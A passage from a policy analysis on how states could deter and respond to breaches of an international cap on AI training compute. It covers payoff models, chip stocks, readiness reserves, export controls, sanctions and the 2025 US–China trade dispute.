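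A run of 10^27 FLOP is also not necessarily an attempt at superintelligence. It might produce a profitable commercial model without the military advantage the argument depends on. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses look alike. They are more hopeful about a limit on superintelligence projects, which they think inspectors could tell apart from most civilian work.

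Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but they change one payoff at a time, which makes the effect of each assumption easier to see. They argue against the view that states should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every field of thought. They start with that view's own payoffs, then lower the payoff from a mutual race because of its dangers, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. Next they lower the payoff from racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Finally they raise the payoff from mutual restraint to reflect what cooperation could achieve. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the deterrence formula shows the effect of each change. The last row uses the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*.

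| Payoffs | Both keep the cap (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Keep the cap alone (S) | Lowest δ that deters a breach | A's gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States A and B, no added risk | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| States A and B, p = 2% | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Case for racing to AGI | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
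| With doubts that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Any | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Any | 1 |
| Race to superintelligence | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Any | 1 |

Under both papers' payoffs, a state still does better by racing once the other side has started. The only exception is the example with p = 2%, where a mutual race is worse than falling behind alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that extinction might be far worse than a rival's supremacy, but they leave this possibility out of their numbers. They also take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no real opponent is certain to. Here B has raced once and A doesn't know whether it will continue, so they would advise A to keep the cap and use other means to make B stop, since racing would make B more likely to continue.

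The two papers differ on enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would have to be very strong and might have to respond to rather small violations. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, though they admit there are few concrete proposals. Their view seems the better one for A and B. The natural deterrent in *The Manhattan Trap* has already failed, since B has just trained a model at ten times the cap. Either B isn't afraid of a race or it is too afraid of A to stay out of one.

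### Why a government might match anyway

Some leaders would match because they doubted the danger. If A's president put p at 0.1%, matching would still gain A 0.9 in each period, and the threat to match would be fully credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons someone might take this view. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and may get useful help from them, so slowing AI down could also slow safety research. Once B is racing, most of the danger may be present whatever A does. A's entry would then add little risk while greatly reducing the chance that B alone would have the technology.

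Others accept the danger but fear permanent inferiority more. A payoff of 0 is rather mild for a state that expects its rival to dominate it from then on. If keeping the cap alone were worth −10, A would gain 11 by matching before counting the added risk, and would do better by matching at any p below 11%. This fear also makes the threat to race credible. The δ needed to deter B doesn't depend on A's payoff from staying out, so at p = 2% it is still 0.33. But A now prefers the −1 from racing to the −10 from staying out, so B should believe the threat. A threat to race therefore deters best when both governments fear a race and A fears losing one even more. If deterrence fails, however, A will join a race it knows to be dangerous.

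Katzke and Futerman give an example of such reasoning, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It regards a loss of control and Chinese supremacy as equally bad, so it accepts a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one and goes ahead, even though this endangers everyone. Clear proof of a Chinese breach would push the 20% higher and strengthen the case for racing. But the example assumes that going ahead removes the Chinese risk altogether. If China might still get there first, the United States faces both risks, and racing has to cut the 20% to roughly 10% just to be no riskier than holding back. Racing could even raise the Chinese risk if China responded by racing harder.

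These fears already appear in American policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 recommendation by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also cite the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls winning the race imperative. A government that signed an AI limit would presumably have moved somewhat away from this position, but its successor might return to it, and a proven breach would give it a good excuse to do so.

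Inferiority might not be permanent, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination may require a very large lead, and that a rival a short way behind could catch up with fewer resources than the leader would need to pull ahead. The rival could also steal the leader's models, and they thought AI companies in 2025 couldn't stop a capable state from doing so. If so, one forbidden run by B wouldn't let it dominate A, and A would have time to try something less dangerous than a race. They admit that AI systems that rapidly improved their successors could turn a short lead into a long one, but reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that neither state remained in control.

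### Smaller and slower ways to match

A could also match only part of B's breach. Suppose it goes halfway and gets half the benefit of matching. If this also adds half the risk, matching still isn't worthwhile, because at p = 2% A gains 0.5 and expects to lose 1. Partial matching makes sense only if the danger grows faster than the benefit. If going halfway adds just a quarter of the risk, A gains 0.5, expects to lose 0.5 and breaks even. B would get 3 (halfway between 5 and 1) without the added risk, but with it B gets 2.5 in each later period. That is less than it would have had from restraint, so the threat deters B if δ is at least 0.8. If A matched slightly less than half of the breach, it would prefer to carry out the threat. If A matched only a quarter, B would get about 3.9 and be better off breaching.

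How fast the danger grows depends on its cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum blame much of it on haste. If they are right, a single announced run of 10^27 FLOP, with plenty of time to test the model, would be much safer than an open-ended contest in which each state tried to outdo the other's latest model. They use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea of a safety range, the level of capability that a developer can handle safely. A could promise to match B only within A's own safety range. This would limit the harm A did to itself, but B might breach by a wide margin because A had promised not to follow it that far.

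Steps short of training add even less risk at first. A could announce a higher cap without using it, reserve chips for a large run, or build the data centre that the run would need. These preparations also let A start racing sooner, and a faster response deters a less patient B. But they do little harm to B in the meantime, because B keeps its lead. They may also be harder to reverse than they look, because A can quickly cancel a planned run but still has the chips. If both states went back under the cap with larger stocks of idle hardware, either could carry out its next breach more quickly. Long pauses create the same problem in Gan's model.

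Getting-Even suggests a more complete bargain. A would train one model of 10^27 FLOP, with B's inspectors present, while B trained nothing above the cap of 10^26, and then both would stop. B would lose its lead, but the cap would again apply to both states. If A had the same 100,000 chips as B, its run would take about 290 days. During that time, B would have to keep its promise to stay under the cap while A openly exceeded it, and A would have to resist starting a second run.

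## When the wronged state lacks the computing power to match

In the examples so far, A has had about as many chips as B. If A has far fewer, B may not worry about A's threat to match B's training run, even if the threat is sincere. A government can lift its own cap quickly, but to train a model above the cap it needs chips, electricity, engineers and time, and B can estimate how much of each A has.

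### From lifting the cap to a trained model

A's first problem is that private companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Companies also use their chips for more than training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving around a billion users. To start a very large training run immediately, A would have to take chips from customers or other research, and either pay the chips' owners or compel them.

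The chips also have to be close together or have very fast connections, because chips training one model constantly exchange results. If A has no site large enough, it must build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months as the fastest actual time for a frontier facility. Electricity can be just as hard to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, so 500,000 similar chips would need about 750 megawatts. A's engineers would also be attempting something new, since they had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, while B's would already have dealt with the problems that arise at ten times that scale.

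Training can begin only after that. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, a chip completes about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^27 FLOP therefore takes about 29 million chip-days, or 58 days on 500,000 chips and 579 days on 50,000. If B has the larger stock and A the smaller, B could complete ten more runs of that size, or a single run of 10^28 FLOP, while A worked on its first. When A finished, its model would match one that B had probably replaced a year earlier.

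The delay weakens A's threat to race. With the original payoffs, the threat deters B only if δ is at least 0.5 over the time A needs to respond. The equivalent annual threshold depends on how long A takes.

| A's position when it learns of the breach | Days until A has a 10^27 model | Lowest yearly δ that deters B |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips free | 58 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 chips, but four months to build a site | 180 | 0.25 |
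| 100,000 chips free | 289 | 0.42 |
| 500,000 chips, but a year to build a site | 423 | 0.55 |
| 50,000 chips free | 579 | 0.65 |

These figures are favorable to A because they assume that A discovers the run at once and that B loses its whole advantage on the day A's model is ready, although by then B may have a better one. However, A could finish sooner by adding chips during the run, though B would be buying chips too. If A's 50,000 chips doubled every nine months, as the performance of AI supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025, and A could put each new chip straight into the run, it would finish in about 356 days.

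### Who has the chips

Researchers compare national stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Using customs data, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries.

China's total computing power is uncertain. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, using two separate methods: counting chips and working back from what Chinese models need. The estimate is reliable only to within about a factor of ten. A later estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, gave those figures in *Китай обходит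 санкции США через облака*, its summary of a South China Morning Post report. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. That gap is much bigger than the customs figures suggest, but the customs figures cover chips for all uses and count them by the country where they ended up.

Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute at that time. Hidden chips are useful for training but do little to deter B, because B doesn't know A could use them to retaliate. If A declared them to inspectors, its threat would be more credible, but it might expose its suppliers.

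Individual sites are easier to assess. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If each H100-equivalent delivered 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 25 days at Colossus 2 and 357 days at Horinger.

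China could nevertheless match a run of that size. A tenth of its estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents would need 63 days, provided it could connect them. A bigger breach would be harder to match. If the United States had 16 times as much compute and both countries devoted the same share to one run, a model that took the United States 58 days would take China about two and a half years. A well-equipped violator can therefore choose a run that its rival can't match in time. Under a very low cap, many more states could threaten to match a breach, though many more could also commit one. Ten times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example, is 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could complete in 29 days.

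European countries are in an intermediate position. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, drawing over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio Europe would have very roughly 3 million, about as many as ChinaTalk's spring estimate for China. But several governments would have to agree on how to use them, and an American company may own the chips on a government's territory.

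A state that falls behind in computing power can't easily make enough chips to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. If the state that broke the limits also supplies the wronged state's chips, its export policy helps determine whether the wronged state could ever retaliate in kind.

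### Ways around the shortage

Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones but trail them by only months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts their best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Tom's Hardware thought the lag might grow to nine months as the United States restricted chip rentals and American companies made their models harder to copy.

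One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an Institute for Progress analysis that found a 16-fold compute advantage would by itself give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. China has rejected American accusations that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously.

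The figure of six and a half months is probably too optimistic for a breach. Distillation works because American companies sell access to their models. B would have strong reason to keep a forbidden model to itself, which would prevent A from distilling it, so the 13-month figure seems the better starting point. A follower can also depend heavily on the leader's knowledge. In Gan's model, diffusion from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and halving it lengthens the follower's catch-up from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. The 81% is derived from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, not measured.

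Stealing B's model would save A the whole training run, so theft is most attractive to a state with few chips. Since the cap covers training, A might claim that it had never exceeded it, though B would be unlikely to see the theft as restraint. A would still need many chips to run the model for many users, and it would have to steal again when B trained a successor. A could legally use an open-weight model instead. This would be inferior to B's model unless B had published its own, but it could still reduce what A loses by staying under the cap. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models need less compute for effective deployment, so China could gain from AI in its factories without the most advanced hardware.

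Better algorithms could make the most difference. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies already concentrate on efficiency, partly because they lack chips. If A found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, it could train a model equal to B's on its 50,000 chips in 58 days. But unless the agreement also restricted research on algorithms, A wouldn't need to retaliate in kind, because it could train an equally capable model with a lawful run of 10^26. The advantage would last only until B learned the method and applied it to ten times as many chips.

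Renting is quicker than building, but the owner of the chips, or the government that licensed their export, can end the lease. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign data centres provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. The American rule of November 2026 is an attempt to cut off that compute. A supplier now needs a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already in a data centre if their use changes.

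ChinaTalk calculates that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, the growth of China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully, and an exemption for commercial recommender systems could become a large loophole. Still, if B controls the chip supply, A shouldn't count on rented chips to respond to B, because those are the ones B could most easily cut off after a breach.

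Allies could lend A their chips if they were independent of B. Ten states with 50,000 chips each would together have the 500,000 needed for a 58-day run, but the chips would be in ten places, and few networks could make them work as one machine. If the allies had signed the limit too, they would have to decide whether lending the chips broke it. B could then accuse all eleven states of abandoning the limit, even though A had meant only to match one run.

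### The dilemma of readiness

A could avoid most of these delays by keeping a reserve of 500,000 idle chips. At the 2025 price of Colossus's chips, $7 billion for 200,000, the reserve would cost about $17.5 billion, and it would soon be out of date. It would let A match B's run in 58 days, which would make A's threat much more believable. But A could also use the reserve to train a forbidden model of its own in the same time, and B could not tell from the chips which purpose they served. The United States accepted a similar ambiguity when it stayed ready to resume nuclear tests.

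If B built a reserve too, inspectors would have two months to catch a training run of 10^27 FLOP on 500,000 chips, compared with 19 months on 50,000. Even competent inspectors might then not report the run until the model was complete.

Gan's results support both sides of this dilemma. Cooperation lasts until month 18.9 of the pause if the wronged state can restart at once, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, so readiness helps sustain the agreement. However, cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. Equal compute makes the agreement even harder to sustain. If a follower six months behind in capability has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither state would pay for that at Gan's baseline cost, so the agreement could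 never start, though it could at half the cost.

Keeping A weak isn't a safe alternative. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain leverage in international negotiations and time to manage risks. A longer lead does slow a follower that cheats, but it can also leave the follower with less to gain from an agreement and more reason to break it. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 10.8 if the leader expects 55% of the strategic control at stake in a race instead of half.

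In states with a large AI industry, the chips that serve customers can also serve as a reserve. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it could move the half that served users into one training run, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 34 days. These chips have an obvious lawful purpose, so they arouse less suspicion than idle ones, but they are just as dangerous if their owner can switch them to training quickly. A state without such an industry would have to buy its reserve in plain view.

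Inspectors could seal a reserve and release it only after confirming a breach. Both states would then know that the reserve wasn't in secret use. A body that neither state controlled would have to hold the key, because B would refuse to open A's reserve after B's own breach, and A might open it early. Finke mentions more ambitious proposals, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. A could then stop B's chips instead of matching B's breach, but Finke assumes that no such system will be available.

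Without one, advance notice is a more modest safeguard. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, roughly how long the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far. If A had to give the same notice before raising its cap, B would have four months to reconsider. But both states would have an excuse to spend those months preparing for a race. Finke sees the same problem in a limit with a fixed expiry date, because developers who expect it to lapse will prepare beforehand.

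### What weaker states have instead

A state that can't match B may still control something B needs. No country can build an advanced AI chip on its own (Associated Press, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. None of these places could win a race against the United States or China, but each could make B's next run harder by withholding its part of the supply chain.

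Such threats would have more force against China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Washington also strongly influences how its partners use their position. After the November rule, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung began pausing shipments to some Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. It is much less clear that Taiwan or South Korea would withhold chips or memory from the United States, which both rely on for their defence.

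Host countries have similar leverage. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia could close these sites to a Chinese violator, but its own access to advanced chips now depends on American licences, as does access for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

States with many customers can retaliate by restricting market access. If B plans to sell access to its forbidden model abroad, a large importer can refuse to buy, which lowers the T that B gets from the breach and also punishes B afterwards. This works poorly if B wants the model for its armed forces. Finke points out that reputation, too, is worth more to a violator if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. Small importers have to look for something else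 the violator values, as Ecuador did in a trade dispute with the European Union.

A coalition of middle powers could make stronger threats. Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That is more than China has, and these countries include most of the indispensable chip suppliers. But the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Finke both begin with the great powers. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the first seats on an executive council and might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", while keeping the number of parties small. Under that plan, the Netherlands could expect a seat sooner than a larger country with no leverage over the chip supply.

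An agreement among middle powers alone couldn't cap what the United States or China trains, but it could commit its members to respond jointly to a breach by either country. Chip suppliers, host countries and large markets would each contribute what they controlled. The members would have to agree on those contributions beforehand, because after a breach the offending state could offer a supplier a defence guarantee and an importer cheap access to its new model. Each would then be tempted to leave the punishment to the others.

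## Export controls, sanctions and trade measures as answers

A state with plenty of chips may still prefer economic pressure to a race. A can make the breach more expensive by restricting what B can buy, sell or finance abroad, while A's own developers stay under the cap. Governments have used such measures for decades, and the United States and China have recently used several of them on each other, so there is better evidence about them than about most other answers.

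### Punishing the violator or slowing its AI work

An economic measure can punish a state for breaching AI limits, so that it decides the breach wasn't worth it, or it can slow the state's AI programme whatever the state decides. A tariff on the state's cars only punishes it, while a ban on selling it chips can do both, although the chips it already has limit how much the ban slows its programme.

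Suppose A stops all chip sales on the day it learns of the breach. B still has its 100,000 chips and can repeat the run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. If its stock had kept doubling every nine months, the repeat would have taken about 217 days, so the ban delays it by only ten weeks. The ban could do much more to stop a run ten times larger. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take B almost eight years with its existing chips, compared with about 2.3 years if its stock kept growing. These figures assume that B can neither make its own chips nor smuggle any in. If it could do either, the ban would delay it less.

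The difference also affects what A can promise in return for compliance. If A lifts a tariff when B goes back under the cap, B's exporters earn more and its AI programme gains very little, but if A resumes chip sales, it supplies hardware that B could use for another breach. A might therefore want to keep the chip ban even after B complied, but if B expected that, it would have less reason to comply.

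### Chips, tools and cloud access

The United States can restrict the most advanced AI chips because American companies design them and its export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington can stop new shipments almost immediately, but resuming them takes longer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers. None had arrived by May, and in July an official described the shipments as very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

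B can get around export controls, most obviously through smuggling, which is already a large source of China's chips. It can also buy from its own manufacturers, who gain customers whenever A withdraws. The controls can be costly for the seller. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year.

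Restrictions on chipmaking tools matter only if B makes its own chips, and they take years to take full effect because factories can keep using the machines they have. A ban on maintaining those machines would work faster. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict China's access to deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and to advanced etching tools. As introduced in April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington imposed its own on their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill's supporters say Chinese companies buy tools for older plants and move them to more advanced ones, so the bill would restrict whole companies instead of individual factories.

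The Netherlands, an American ally, would bear much of the cost, since the Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the latest version of the bill no longer bans maintenance but requires companies to ask for American permission. Washington could therefore quickly threaten to refuse that permission.

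Cloud access is the only part of B's compute that A can take back, because B rents the chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the American rule of November 2026 restricts this access indirectly, by requiring licences for foreign data centres and their chip suppliers. If a data centre won't identify its customers, its chip supplier must assume that it needs a licence. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than a century on the number of chips the rule allows without a licence, so B couldn't train a forbidden model in one place and stay below the threshold. But B could still hide the tenant's ownership or misuse the exemption for recommender systems.

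Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access, which the rule would restrict, might supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The cost to American companies is disputed. According to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia's Colette Kress replied that other buyers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, cutting off B costs A very little while chips are scarce.

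### Minerals, money and tariffs

China has a comparable hold over critical minerals. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A shortage could eventually slow chip production, but it would also hit makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons who have nothing to do with AI. How soon manufacturers feel the shortage depends on their stockpiles.

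Mineral controls can also hurt countries outside the dispute. When China began requiring licences for rare-earth exports in 2025, deliveries to Europe slowed and some firms there had to stop production. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests that China may have intended this as a warning against joining American trade measures. China can restore supplies by issuing licences, but customers who have been cut off once have a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

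Financial sanctions are mainly an American and European instrument, because so many international payments and reserves are in dollars and euros. Within days, A could freeze B's foreign assets or forbid its own banks to deal with the companies that trained the model. The sanctions might make it harder for those companies to buy foreign chips, but wouldn't stop them from using the chips they already have. B could prepare by moving its reserves and using banks that do little business in dollars. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine. Sanctions also take business away from A's own banks, and other governments may keep less money where A can freeze it. A can lift the sanctions with a signature, but banks may still avoid B in case the sanctions return, as many did with Iran.

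Any country that imports a lot can use tariffs, and can raise or lower them within days. Tariffs don't directly affect B's AI programme. Importers in A pay them and pass on some of the cost to their customers, while B's exporters may avoid them by sending goods through third countries. A court can also block tariffs. In May 2025 the US Court of International Trade ordered the government to remove some of its tariffs on China, although the order didn't take effect while the government appealed.

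| Instrument | Who holds it | When it hurts | Main leaks | Main cost to the sender | Reversal | Does it slow AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States and its manufacturing partners | Months to years | Smuggling, domestic chips | Lost sales | Quick in law, slow in practice | Yes, more as time passes |
| Chipmaking tools | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Years, or sooner without maintenance | Transfers between factories | Lost sales, quarrels with allies | Slow | Only if B makes chips |
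| Cloud access | States that supply or host the chips | Days to months | Hidden tenants, exemptions | Lost rent and chip sales | Quick | Yes, soon |
| Critical minerals | China | Weeks to months | Stockpiles, resale, new mines | Lost sales, new competitors | Quick for licences, slow for trust | Indirectly |
| Financial sanctions | United States, Europe | Days to months | Other currencies and banks | Lost business, less trust in the currency | Quick in law, slow in practice | Slightly |
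| Tariffs | Any large importer | Days to weeks | Rerouted goods | Higher prices at home | Quick | No |

### Spent leverage

A can threaten to take away only what B still has. Suppose that buying A's chips is worth 1 to B in each period. If A sells chips while B keeps the cap, and would respond to a breach by both racing and stopping the sales, B's loss in each later period rises from 2 to 3. The lowest δ that deters B then falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But if A banned the sales years ago to stay ahead commercially, it can no longer threaten to stop them, so the figure remains 0.5, though the ban may still slow B's AI work.

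A can recover the leverage by offering to lift the ban, but the timing matters. If A makes chip sales part of the original agreement, B again has something to lose. If A waits for a breach and then offers chips in return for compliance, B learns that it can get chips by breaching. Either way, A gives up some of the competitive advantage the ban was meant to protect.

Renting computing power to B gives A more leverage over B's future conduct than selling it hardware, because A can withdraw access. A could also set the amount so that B couldn't use it to exceed the cap without A noticing. Recent American policy has instead opened a licensed route for H200 sales, in January 2026, and restricted cloud access, in November.

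### What the United States has left to threaten

American chip controls date from October 2022, so the United States has already used much of this leverage. It doesn't license sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, or of the newer Vera Rubin chips, and therefore can't threaten to withhold either in response to a breach.

The United States has shown that it will bargain away export controls. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, without a licence. China wanted the chips, and the United States wanted rare earths. American negotiators insisted that the ban was not up for discussion, but three months later the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Treasury Secretary Bessent then called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia,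 AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*).

The H200 shows why such an offer may be worth less than it seems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires officials to consider each application separately and caps a product's total shipments to China at half of its shipments to American customers. A congressional committee found that by May the government had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips that companies had asked to ship. Beijing then kept out most of the approved chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China when Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

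Chinese companies wanted the chips more than their government did. Beijing was trying to build up domestic suppliers, and it may have suspected that Washington would later use any dependence on American chips against it. Beijing might respond differently to an offer of Blackwells. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek and other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwells despite the ban. If he is right, a legal supply would be valuable to them, but the ban is also not fully working.

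Washington still has some leverage. It could withdraw the remaining licences, refuse permission to maintain chipmaking tools, or restrict chip-design software, as it did briefly in 2025. The cloud rule of November 2026 uses up part of that leverage, although officials can still grant or refuse individual licences.

Congress may soon make the older controls harder to bargain with. By early December its leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A president who wanted to offer those chips in return for a limit on AI development would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. The ban would also be more durable, as its supporters want.

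### The dispute over chip controls

Supporters of export controls think the controls have slowed China's AI development and could slow it further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that selling H200 chips to China would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". Supporters see smuggling and cloud rental as reasons to close the loopholes, and they can argue that Chinese companies wouldn't go to such trouble for chips that made no difference.

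Critics of export controls on AI chips worry about repeating the best-known American precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for that measure compares it to the chip controls, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. The growth is real, but the chip count exaggerates Huawei's progress, because each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best and Huawei's total output of computing power is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. It is also hard to tell how much of the growth the controls caused, since Beijing has kept American chips out even when Washington allowed them.

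The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a broader case against the controls. It puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and argues that the controls have blocked international work on AI safety. It also warns that China might act against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive advance. The claim about safety work now looks too strong, since the American and Chinese governments have agreed to an AI dialogue with the controls still in force. They might have agreed sooner, or to more, without the controls.

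Both sides include companies with money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile for a state enforcing an AI limit than they are in the American debate. Controls imposed before an agreement are useful even if they deter nothing, because they leave B with fewer chips with which to breach it. But they also give B a grievance and a reason to build its own supply, and if B succeeds, A can no longer use them to slow or threaten B. The critics' strongest point is about retaliation, and there is a great deal of evidence for it from 2025.

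### The exchange of 2025

The dispute grew out of an earlier one over chips. In December 2024 the United States added controls on chipmaking equipment, and China stopped exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Observers widely saw the halt as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The main steps of the following year are listed in the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*, RNZ (2025) and Modern Diplomacy's *Timeline of Trump's Escalating Trade War with China in 2025* (2025).

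| Date in 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 February | Imposes a 10% tariff, citing fentanyl | Announces targeted tariffs and export controls |
| 4 March | Raises it to 20% | Imposes tariffs on American farm goods |
| 2–4 April | Announces a further 34% | Matches the 34% and requires licences for seven rare earths |
| 8–11 April | Raises the additional tariff to 84%, then 125% | Matches both increases |
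| 12 May, Geneva | Cuts it to 10% for 90 days | Does the same and agrees to remove its recent non-tariff measures |
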